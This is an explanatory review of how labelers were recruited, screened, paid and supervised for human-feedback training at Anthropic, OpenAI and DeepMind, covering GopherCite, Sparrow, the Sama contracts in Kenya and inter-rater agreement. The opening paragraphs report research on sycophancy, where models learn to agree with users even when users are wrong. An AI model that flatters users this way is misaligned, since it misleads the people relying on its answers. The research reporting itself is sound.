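Anthropic's labelers judged replies to their own messages, so they often chose between a reply that agreed with them and one that didn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) described each pair of replies in the helpfulness data by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the labeler's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

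Even the best predictors of labelers' choices can be weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much labelers favored replies that agreed with the user. They used a language model to grade how far each reply went along with the user's claim in 18,060 of Anthropic's comparisons where the user had made one. The preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. So when the two replies differed, labelers chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time.

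Labelers were often right to prefer the more agreeable response. The gap between "more agreeable" and "less agreeable" was 14.5 points when the user had made a correct factual claim, and 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or other people. It also shrank from 12.5 points when little was at stake to 2.9 points when a lot was. Contested moral questions were an exception, with a gap of 14.7 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that labelers like flattery and models learn to supply it. They add that a model could still learn the wrong habit from sound labels, because if users are usually right, agreeing with them usually earns a reward, and the model may keep agreeing when they are wrong.

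## 2022: DeepMind's raters for GopherCite and Sparrow

When DeepMind's researchers applied human feedback to language models in 2022, they asked labelers to judge separately whether an answer made sense, whether a quotation supported it, and whether a chatbot had broken one particular rule. These questions were narrower than the one Anthropic gave its red team, whose members picked the more harmful of two replies and decided for themselves what counted as harm.

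### Plausible and supported

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. GopherCite read pages found by Google Search, wrote a short answer, and quoted one of the pages word for word. OpenAI's WebGPT, released three months earlier, could cite several passages.

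A labeler saw a question with two answers, each next to its quotation, and could tick two boxes for each answer. An answer was "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It was "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the labeler that the whole answer was true. The labeler then picked the better answer or called a tie, and gave a reason of at least seven words. If only one answer earned both ticks, the labeler was supposed to pick that one.

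The boxes are for different faults. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, GopherCite gave a date in 1977, but the lines it quoted contained no date, so the answer was plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quotation contained that claim, so the answer was supported, but it did not explain why.

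Labelers could use only what was on the screen. DeepMind instructed them not to search the web and, for questions answered from Wikipedia, to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

### Twenty-four out of a hundred

The researchers found labelers on an online crowd platform, which they don't name. They accepted only people in the UK who spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first qualifying test, 100 of these people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. To pass, a person had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of the three questions (plausible, supported and preferred), leaving out ties. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 "super raters", who provided all the human judgments used for training.

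DeepMind's cutoff was higher than the 75% that OpenAI had set for InstructGPT, and it removed three quarters of a group that already had degrees and the right first language. But the test had only 20 comparisons, so someone who agreed with the researchers on 75% of preferences in the long run would still match them on 17 or more about 23% of the time, though passing also required good scores on the other two questions. The people who passed probably agreed with the researchers somewhat less often in their later work than on the test, but Menick and colleagues don't report a rate measured after the work began.

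Every labeler also took a shorter check before each new task. It had four easy examples, and after each one the labeler saw the right answer and the reason for it. The researchers discarded the work of the about 15% of people who got fewer than three right.

The researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 comparisons. People judged about 27,400 of these, and software made the other 5,817 by rewriting entries from a public fact-checking dataset. Instead of having people write demonstrations, as OpenAI's contractors had for WebGPT, the researchers used the original Gopher to generate tens of thousands of answers from a few examples. They trained the first version of GopherCite on the answers that labelers had marked both plausible and supported.

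### Supported answers that were false

Labelers found the best version's answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported 80% of the time, close to the 84% for answers and passages that people had selected. The rate was 67% for questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum that OpenAI had also used. When the system declined the 30% of questions on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, the rates rose to over 90% and over 80%, respectively. Each test had only about 120 questions, so the margins of error are around six or seven points.

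Six held-out labelers judged each answer to the Reddit questions, and the majority decided. They preferred GopherCite's answers to the top Reddit replies 43% of the time, counting a tie as half. This was a harder test than WebGPT's because the researchers kept only Reddit replies that included links.

On TruthfulQA's misconception questions, labelers rated 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were both true and informative. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan.

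The labelers' comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true. The instructions told them to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false, so some of these ticks were mistakes. Menick and colleagues partly blamed the task. People don't write web pages denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a true answer would have had no supporting quote.

### One rule at a time

Six months later, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot that could also search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described building it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and divided these aims into 23 rules. The rules included "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They added one of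 the rules, a general one against harmful statements, for an experiment.

The researchers divided the aims up partly because earlier research had found that broad words such as "toxicity" mean different things to different people. Separate rules also let them see which kinds of failure were common and send labelers to look for the ones they had little data on. If two rules conflict, a laboratory can change their relative weight later without collecting new labels.

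Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to keep their savings in the bank or buy shares. Reply A tells them to buy shares. Reply B tells them that shares can fall in value, but adds that the chatbot learned this from its father. A labeler who has to choose the less harmful reply will probably pick B, and the reward model then learns to score B higher despite the false claim about a father. With separate rules, the labeler checks each reply for financial advice and for pretending to have a human identity. The labeler finds that A breaks the first rule and B breaks the second, so the laboratory knows what to fix in each.

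The researchers took the harm rules from published work on harmful language and consulted a legal expert at DeepMind about medical, legal and financial advice. They didn't base most of the rules on failures they had seen in the model, because the original chatbot was seldom harmful unless someone provoked it. They kept each rule short enough to understand on its own, since a labeler might see a different one in every task.

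### Two tasks for Sparrow's labelers

In the first task, a labeler read an unfinished conversation and picked the best way to continue it, usually from four options. A model wrote both sides of the conversation, so labelers also chose the best messages for the imaginary user. For Sparrow's replies, they first said whether the chatbot should search the web, then marked whether each reply was plausible and, if it came with a quotation, whether it was supported. This task produced about 50,000 comparisons, and the team reused another 23,400 from GopherCite.

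In the second task, the labeler saw one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it. The same person then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers collected 14,576 conversations this way. Labelers made 4,302 judgments on whether the model claimed feelings or opinions but only 284 on sexual aggression, because the researchers limited work on distressing subjects and labelers could skip it.

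Sparrow's labelers again came from an unnamed crowd platform and met the same requirements as GopherCite's. About 81% were White and 54% were women. Glaese and colleagues don't give the total number of labelers, but it was at least 209, the number who answered a survey after judging conversations against the rules.

Before starting, labelers completed five to ten practice tasks written by the researchers, and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. For comparing replies and judging rules, the researchers kept data only from people who got at least 75% of a set of clear-cut examples right. For the rule-breaking task, they asked labelers simple questions about the instructions. These checks could catch someone who had misunderstood the task, but unlike GopherCite's qualifying test, they weren't meant to find people who shared the researchers' judgment on ordinary items.

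### Did specific rules improve agreement?

The researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the original chatbot. In half of them, labelers tried to get it to break a specific rule, and in the other half they tried to get it to break the general one. Other labelers then judged every conversation against every rule. Two people judged each rule, and no one judged more than five rules for the same conversation. The table gives their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the figure for choosing between replies.

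| Judgment | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|
| Which of three replies is best | 0.44 |
| Whether the chatbot broke the general rule against harm | 0.37 |
| Whether it broke any of the specific harm rules | 0.53 |

The first row corresponds to 67% raw agreement, which Glaese and colleagues call fairly low. Because these raters had three options instead of two, their agreement is about as good as the 72% among OpenAI's labelers on Reddit summaries.

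The gap between the other two rows is probably too large to be chance, but it may overstate the benefit of specific rules. The researchers merged the answers on all the specific rules into one verdict, so two labelers counted as agreeing even if one saw an insult and the other saw a stereotype. The specific rules also covered things that are easy to spot, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body. Labelers agreed less on some individual rules than on the general rule, including the rule against microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias).

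Specific rules helped labelers find problems. People trying to get Sparrow to break a particular rule succeeded more often than people looking for harm in general, even though the second group could see the full list of rules. This was clear with financial advice, which few people seem to think of as harm. But the general rule against harm was useful too, because in about 3% of the conversations aimed at it, labelers found harms that no specific rule covered.

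The researchers also trained two classifiers on the same few hundred conversations. One checked each rule separately and the other predicted only whether any rule had been broken. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first classifier correctly picked the one that broke a rule 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%. But both classifiers learned from rule-by-rule labels and they were built differently, so this isn't evidence that people give better answers to specific questions.

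Later studies give indirect, mixed evidence. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 when labelers sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. It averaged 0.67 on the narrower question of whether hate was violent, but only 0.25 on whether a tweet was a scam. Labelers still gave the same answer about scams more than 97% of the time because scams were so rare.

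*DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, reports agreement of only 0.09 on replies in its pity category, and much better agreement on physical harm and stereotyping. Agreement was generally strong on a broad question in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where labelers rated harmfulness on a single five-point scale and most disagreements were only one step apart. Going by these results, a narrow question probably helps when the answer is visible in the text, as with a threat, and helps much less when the answer depends on tone.

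### What the rules changed in Sparrow

The finished Sparrow generated eight replies each time and used the one its reward models scored highest. Labelers tried to make it break one of 18 rules and judged their own attempts, reporting success in 8% of conversations. The original chatbot broke the rules roughly three times as often, according to DeepMind's announcement, as quoted in Praxis' *Safer Chatbot for Responsible AI*.

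When the team trained a version using only preference labels, labelers liked its replies much more, but it broke more rules.

Sparrow did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that they had too little data on these rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since they had 1,168 judgments on medical advice and fewer than half as many on threats, where Sparrow did improve. They also suggest that the web contains convincing pages of medical advice, and that many of the people comparing replies had never done the rule task and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke a rule.

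When Sparrow answered a factual question with a quotation, labelers found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. GopherCite's figure was 67%, but on different questions. On GopherCite's Reddit questions, a version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54%, compared with 59% for GopherCite. The researchers checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and judged around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

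Labelers who judge one conversation at a time can't catch bias that shows up only across many conversations, even with better rules. For example, a chatbot may hardly ever mention women when people ask about notable scientists, yet never state a stereotype that a labeler could mark as breaking a rule. Sparrow's training made the model worse on some tests of this kind of bias.

DeepMind did not release Sparrow as a product. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, called it a proof of concept that wasn't ready, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot*.

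### Statements that a divided group can accept

The GopherCite and Sparrow teams treated disagreement between labelers as a sign of a problem, but another DeepMind team wanted people who disagreed. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla to write statements that people with different political views could all endorse.

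They recruited 3,211 people in the UK through a crowd platform and put them in 746 groups of four or five. Each session covered several questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Everyone had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, with pasting disabled. The model generated several statements for the group from these opinions. Each person then rated every statement from 1 to 7, once for how much they agreed with it and once for how well it was written. Later they rated all the statements again in a new order.

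The researchers used the second round of ratings to check quality, dropping about a third of the people because their two sets of ratings differed too much. This check suits questions without a right answer because people with unusual opinions can pass as easily as anyone else, whereas a test of agreement with the researchers would have removed people for their politics.

Unlike the usual kind, the reward model also read one person's opinion along with a statement and predicted how much *that person* would agree. The system then combined the predictions for everyone in the group. Suppose the predicted ratings for one statement are 6, 6, 6 and 2, and for another 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average (5 against 4.75), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 2). The researchers tried choosing statements by average, by minimum and by other methods, and found no reliable difference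 in how much people agreed with the results.

People preferred the trained model's statements to those of untrained versions more than 70% of the time. They preferred its best statement to the best opinion by another member of their group 65% of the time, though those opinions weren't written as compromises. Group members started on opposite sides in about half the rounds, and in 41% of those rounds the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, so the model was using what people wrote rather than just producing pleasant generalities. The team had removed questions likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, so the results don't cover the most bitter disputes.

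More recent work on harm ratings supports treating some disagreement as information. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that ten of 13 personal traits helped predict how harmful people would judge a text to be. Together they explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while the texts themselves explained most of it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that more consistent people in the same data tended to give higher harm ratings, so a laboratory that kept only consistent labelers could end up with a stricter model.

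### What researchers and labelers told each other

DeepMind's papers describe researchers and labelers communicating mostly through the rating software. Researchers explained their judgments in the practice tasks, and GopherCite's labelers typed a reason for each choice. Sparrow's labelers had a box for concerns about their well-being. After some wrote that they felt bad about things they had typed to provoke the chatbot, the researchers added a line to the instructions saying they understood that the conversations might not reflect people's real beliefs. The papers don't mention a shared chat room or calls like those OpenAI's labelers had. Regular communication is one of the five guidelines for such projects in Partnership on AI's *Feedback on PAI's Guidelines and Resources*. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes DeepMind's work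 on adopting that organization's recommendations.

The Sparrow researchers discussed hard cases with one another. In one conversation, a user asked for help finding a boyfriend "like you", and Sparrow replied that it was "clearly not a male". On Slack, one researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed. A third noticed that the reply might imply that Sparrow was female. Glaese and colleagues argue that subtle cases need this kind of discussion, but their labelers judged such conversations separately from one another.

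The Sparrow paper discloses more about its labelers than was usual, including an ethics review and tables of age, income and ethnicity. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) found that papers at leading AI conferences gave such details far less often than psychology papers did. But the Sparrow paper doesn't report how often labelers agreed with the researchers or how much of the work each labeler did, so readers can't tell whether a few people supplied much of the data, as happened with WebGPT.

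## Pay, credit and working conditions

OpenAI's researchers reported paying labelers by the hour for the Reddit summaries and WebGPT, but did not publish the rate. Under hourly pay, labelers don't lose money by rereading a difficult pair of answers, as they would if they earned a fixed price per task.

| Project | Basis of pay | Published rate | Labelers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots, 2017 | Not given | None | 4, plus unnamed others |
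| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Hourly | None | 36 of about 80 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Hourly | None | 35 of 56 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Not given | None | 39 of about 40 |
| Anthropic's red team, Mechanical Turk | Per five conversations | $7.50 to $9.50 | None of 307 |
| Anthropic's red team, Upwork | Hourly | $20 | None of 17 |

The 2017 paper used the minimum wage to estimate what an experiment would cost, but it didn't report what the contractors earned.

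### What Anthropic's red team earned

Ganguli and colleagues found that people on Mechanical Turk could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour. At that pace, the work paid at least $15 to $19 an hour, which met California's 2022 minimum wage of $15. At the lower price of $7.50 a set, however, anyone who took more than 30 minutes earned less than that minimum. A set that took 35 minutes paid about $12.90 an hour.

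The researchers estimated that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000. This fits the published prices. The 38,961 attempts make about 7,800 sets, which would cost $58,000 to $74,000 at Mechanical Turk rates. The roughly 50 people who made 80% of the attempts would have earned about $900 to $1,200 each, and the others about $50 each. Anthropic collected the data over about eight months, so this was a side income for nearly everyone. By contrast, WebGPT's five busiest contractors worked around 500 hours each, which is closer to a temporary job.

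According to Ganguli and colleagues, engineers' time and computing raised the cost of the red-team data to at least ten times what the labelers were paid.

### DeepMind's living-wage policy

In the Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues describe a DeepMind policy of paying people at least the living wage for their location, but don't give a rate. The Partnership on AI guidelines in Jindal's 2022 case study of DeepMind include the same requirement. Under the guidelines, research teams should also try out a task on a small scale, recruit suitable workers and test the instructions.

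A policy like this helps researchers who have never hired anyone know what they should pay. But it doesn't show what labelers actually earned, especially if they were paid per task at a price based on an expected working speed.

### Names in the acknowledgments

OpenAI credited labelers by name in its papers' acknowledgments, not as authors. The share of labelers named rose from under half for the Reddit summaries to nearly all for InstructGPT. Nakano and colleagues named all ten of their Upwork contractors and 25 of the 46 from Surge AI. Four of these appear only by first name, or by first name and initial, so some contractors may have preferred partial anonymity. Such a preference could also explain some of the missing names, since the lists don't show who declined to be named and who was left out.

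The lists also show how long some people stayed. Six people Stiennon and colleagues thanked in 2020 are named again in the 2022 InstructGPT acknowledgments. None of the WebGPT names appear on either list, which suggests that OpenAI built that team separately.

Ganguli et al. thanked colleagues, people who commented on drafts, and the content-safety professionals they interviewed, but named none of the 324 people who attacked the model. This was reasonable, because the released data identify each person only by a number, and few people would want their name attached to a collection of attempts to obtain abuse and criminal advice. Still, Anthropic knew the 17 Upwork contractors better than the others and could have let them choose whether to be named.

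### What OpenAI's labelers thought of the job

Along with the anonymous survey about nationality, age and education, the InstructGPT researchers sent their labelers five statements about the work. Nineteen people replied. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions were clear | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
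| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall, I'm glad I did this task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Labelers also said they appreciated how helpful the researchers were and how much they communicated.

These survey results are very good for any job, but about half the team didn't answer. If all of the roughly 21 people who didn't answer had thought the pay was unfair, only about 43% of the team would have considered it fair. That is an extreme assumption, but unhappy workers may well be less likely to fill in a survey.

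The labelers who replied were answering the people who gave them work. The survey was anonymous, but that offered limited protection in a team of forty. Seven countries had only one respondent each, so anyone who could match the two sets of answers could have identified those seven. Only six respondents agreed that the task was repetitive, so they weren't simply agreeing with every statement. They may still have been flattering the researchers, since someone who wanted to please them would also have avoided calling the task repetitive.

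What counts as "fair" pay also depends on where a labeler lives. The team included Bangladeshis and Americans, and the same rate could seem generous in Dhaka but poor in Chicago. Without knowing the rate, a reader can't tell whether labelers were comparing it with local wages, other online work, or what OpenAI could afford.

Nakano and colleagues had surveyed WebGPT's labelers with the same five statements, collecting 41 answers to each over three rounds. The same person could answer in every round, so between 14 and 41 people responded. The vast majority enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and were glad they had done it, while a significant minority found it repetitive. The survey covered only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, more than five hours of comparisons at the average pace, so it left out those who quit during or soon after the trial, who were probably the least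 satisfied.

The WebGPT researchers made it easier for contractors to complain by asking what would make the work more engaging and which tools would help. They told contractors to write "N/A" only if they really couldn't think of anything. Contractors can suggest a better tool more comfortably than they can tick a box saying the pay is unfair.

### Protecting people who read harmful text

Before Anthropic's red team began, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had worked on the safety of content moderators at large technology companies, and adopted much of their advice. The researchers let red team members choose their subjects and warned them in the instructions about what they might see. They also suggested taking walks, having tea with a friend, practicing mindfulness, limiting time on the task, and switching to less harmful work.

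Anthropic's researchers considered reviewing other people's red-teaming attempts riskier for workers than making them, because a reviewer doesn't choose the subject. They therefore gave the reviewing only to Upwork contractors, whom they knew better than the Mechanical Turk workers. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they could talk with one another and with the researchers every day in a shared Slack channel.

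The professionals had also advised paying for time worked, because quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material. Anthropic did this for the reviewers, who earned at least $20 an hour. Most of the people making the attempts worked through Mechanical Turk and were paid a fixed amount per set, so they earned nothing during the breaks that the instructions recommended between sets.

Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers how the work had made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). They received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The highest averages were 1.73 for "attentive" and 1.33 for "active". "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "hostile" 0.16, while "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid" each averaged 0.24.

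The averages are reassuring, but workers could still have had a few bad days. Three or four "very upset" responses among 49 could alone produce an average of about 0.3. The researchers had hoped to track people over time by surveying them after every 100 conversations, but they sent the surveys by hand through Slack and the replies were sporadic.

Ganguli and colleagues report that red team members enjoyed their work, but their published survey figures come from the Upwork reviewers, who had the closest contact with the researchers and the most support. There are no comparable figures for the 307 people on Mechanical Turk. One reviewer wrote, "Happy to do more of these." The comment may well be sincere, but a freelancer who wanted more work would also have reason to say it to a client.

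### Sama's workers in Kenya

The most detailed evidence about pay concerns a kind of labeling different from human feedback. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described workers in Kenya who read disturbing text for OpenAI. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco labeling vendor that calls itself an "ethical AI" company. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously to protect their livelihoods, and TIME reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

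The workers read individual passages and labeled each by the kind of harmful content it contained. OpenAI used these labels to train software to detect such text. It confirmed that the workers contributed to a detection tool it later built into ChatGPT, and that their work helped remove toxic text from training data. The InstructGPT labelers, who ranked answers, were a separate team.

OpenAI began sending passages to Sama in November 2021, two months before it made the InstructGPT models the default for customers. It signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject.

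### From $12.50 to $1.32 an hour

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Most were junior labelers called agents, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for accuracy and speed. An agent who beat every target took home up to $1.44 an hour, and a senior labeler who checked agents' work could make up to $2.

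Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Agents took home less than that, though the comparison isn't exact if the $1.52 is before tax, as minimum wages usually are.

At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 would buy 16,000 hours of work. On Perrigo's figures, the workers would have taken home between $21,000 and $32,000 of that. Sama disputed those figures and told TIME that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but it wouldn't say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It also said the $12.50 covered its premises, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders as well as agents' salaries. Some gap between price and pay is therefore normal, but even Sama's highest figure is only about 30% of the price. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for paying the workers.

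### What the work did to them

Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. One worker told Perrigo about recurring visions after reading an account of sexual abuse, and called the work "torture". All four people interviewed said it had scarred them mentally.

Workers also disagreed with Sama about how many passages they had to read. Three workers said Sama expected 150 to 250 in a nine-hour shift, which allows two to four minutes each. Sama said the number was 70, which allows nearly eight minutes each. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so at the faster pace a worker would barely have had time to read the longest ones. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

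Sama offered counseling, but all four workers called it unhelpful and said pressure to produce made sessions rare. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called this incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could see a counselor one to one, that they could refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

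Four people's accounts can't establish how all three dozen felt, and people who have suffered may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's survey could be biased in the opposite direction, because its reviewers were answering the company that paid them. The difference in working conditions is clearer than the difference in how people felt. Anthropic's reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, earned at least $20 an hour, and talked with the researchers daily. Sama was an intermediary between its workers and OpenAI. In March 2022, one of those workers asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous. The document recording her question contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

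### Why Sama ended the contracts

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, some belonged to OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files.

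Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. It gave the image project as the reason, but workers said their managers had told them the company was reacting to Perrigo's earlier TIME story about Sama employees who moderated content for Facebook. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, that story led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote by the affected workers to form a union. Three days after the story appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work was ending, so both explanations may be true.

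The cancellation spared the workers further exposure, but Sama moved most of them to work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that managers said they wanted to protect employees from such content, and the team replied that the work supported their families. OpenAI and Sama both said that OpenAI never paid the full $200,000, and OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all text labeling and content moderation and focus on labeling data for computer vision.

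## Did selection and close supervision produce better labels?

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI credited the quality of their Reddit summary labels to training, a chat room and regular feedback, and presented the labelers' high agreement with researchers as the result. A direct test of this claim would give the same items to two teams, one closely managed and one left alone. None of the three laboratories published such a test, but they did publish agreement figures.

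| Project | Who was compared | Options | Ties | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | Researcher and labeler | 4 | No tie option | 38% | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | Two labelers | 4 | No tie option | 46% | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | Two researchers | 4 | No tie option | 61% | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researcher and labeler, one kind of pair | 2 | Excluded | 77% | 0.54 |
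| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researcher and labeler, all training data | 2 | Excluded | 73% | 0.46 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two researchers, one kind of pair | 2 | Excluded | 73% | 0.46 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Researcher and labeler | 2 | Half an agreement | 74% | 0.46 to 0.48 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two screened labelers | 2 | Not clear | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two held-out labelers | 2 | Not clear | 77.3% | 0.55 |
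| Anthropic, 2022 | Researcher and labeler | 2 | Not clear | 63% | 0.26 |

The table gives mixed evidence that selection and close supervision produced better labels. Researcher-labeler agreement was lowest in the 2019 project, where researchers had little contact with labelers, and in Anthropic's, where they did not select labelers based on agreement. But the highest value in the table belongs to InstructGPT's held-out labelers, who took no screening test.

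The rows in the table also differ in how hard the choices were. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and the poster's own. Corrected for chance, those rates are 0.30 and 0.60. That difference, for the same kind of judge, is slightly larger than the gap between Anthropic's figure and the best in the table.

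Correcting for chance doesn't fully remove the effect of the number of options either. Suppose two people always rank four summaries identically, except that they swap the top two. They would never agree on the best of the four, but if they compared the same summaries in pairs, they would agree on five of the six pairs. The question format may therefore explain some of the difference between the 2019 and 2020 rows.

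Agreement rates also depend on how researchers treat ties. Suppose two labelers agree on 80% of clear pairs and 50% of close ones, and a fifth of the pairs are close. They agree on 74% overall. If they call the close pairs ties and the researchers exclude those, the rate rises to 80%, even though the labelers' judgment hasn't changed.

### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The best evidence for close supervision is OpenAI's improvement at summarizing Reddit posts between two projects. Many of the same researchers worked on both, and the posts came from the same collection. But OpenAI changed almost everything else, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from supervision.

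| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who managed the labelers | Scale AI | OpenAI's researchers |
| When labels arrived | During training, within about half an hour | In large batches |
| The choice | Best of four | Better of two, on a nine-point scale |
| Posts | Cut off at 500 tokens | Complete, none over 512 tokens |
| Longest summary | 75 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 or 6.7 billion |
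| Policy's starting point | Usually the original GPT-2 | A model trained on human-written summaries |

Several of these changes would make labeling easier even without supervision. A short summary of a complete post is easier to judge than a longer summary of a post that may stop midway.

Easier choices probably don't fully explain the rise in researcher-labeler agreement, though, because the researchers' corrected agreement with each other barely changed. The two trends differ by two to three standard errors, so the labelers probably did move toward the researchers' standard.

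Training by the researchers should produce that result, but other causes may have contributed. The 2020 team recruited from more places and had labelers write down what each summary meant before they saw the post. Collecting labels in batches also gave the researchers time to find bad labels before using them. The effects of batching and supervision are hard to separate even in principle, because researchers can't discuss last week's disagreements with labelers if the labels went straight into training.

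The quality of the finished models is even weaker evidence of how good the labels were. Labelers preferred the 2019 model's summaries to the posters' own 96% of the time, compared with 70% for the best model in 2020, but the 2019 labelers were rewarding copied sentences.

Larger reward models are also more accurate, whatever the quality of the labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, going from 774 million parameters to 6.7 billion, a little over three doublings, would add between five and six points.

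*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment on a simple grid game that included a control group, which the summary project lacked. Researchers trained one group to compare clips by the points collected and another by how far the play fell short of the best possible. A third group received neither kind of training. All three groups then compared clips from the same game. A laboratory could test its onboarding in the same way by giving a random half of its recruits the usual feedback and the other half only written instructions.

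### Screening labelers and dropping the weakest

Two results from OpenAI are the main evidence against strict selection. InstructGPT's held-out labelers agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. In 2020, leaving out the weaker labelers' data didn't improve the reward model.

The InstructGPT result is weak evidence because the two groups judged different material. The screening test was also meant to find people who would notice upsetting text, but Ouyang and colleagues report that only 6.9% of the ranking prompts in the training set had sensitive content. Even if screening had raised agreement on those prompts by 20 percentage points, overall agreement would have risen by only about 1.4 points. To find out whether the test worked, the researchers needed to compare the two groups on sensitive prompts alone.

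In the 2020 result, the labels OpenAI had already bought from weaker labelers were still worth keeping. But a laboratory should care a great deal about accuracy when choosing whom to hire next, because if mistakes are independent, it takes a majority vote of eleven people who are each right 65% of the time to match one person who is right 85% of the time.

### When researchers are the wrong standard

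All of this assumes that a label is better when a researcher would have chosen it. Even Ziegler and colleagues doubted this. They often judged their models' output themselves because they trusted one another to do the task honestly, but they felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results and did so only once.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, argue that researchers who agree on only 60% or 73% of summaries make a poor baseline. They are also wary of the 95% agreement that OpenAI's researchers reached after discussion. Psychologists have found that people in groups tend to conform, so a shared answer isn't necessarily better than the answers they first gave separately.

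Hagendorff and Fabi propose that handpicked experts set the standard, but only once those experts agree often enough. Their own objection still applies, because the quickest way to raise agreement is to let the experts talk until someone gives in. Having them judge separately, using the same written criteria, would avoid this.

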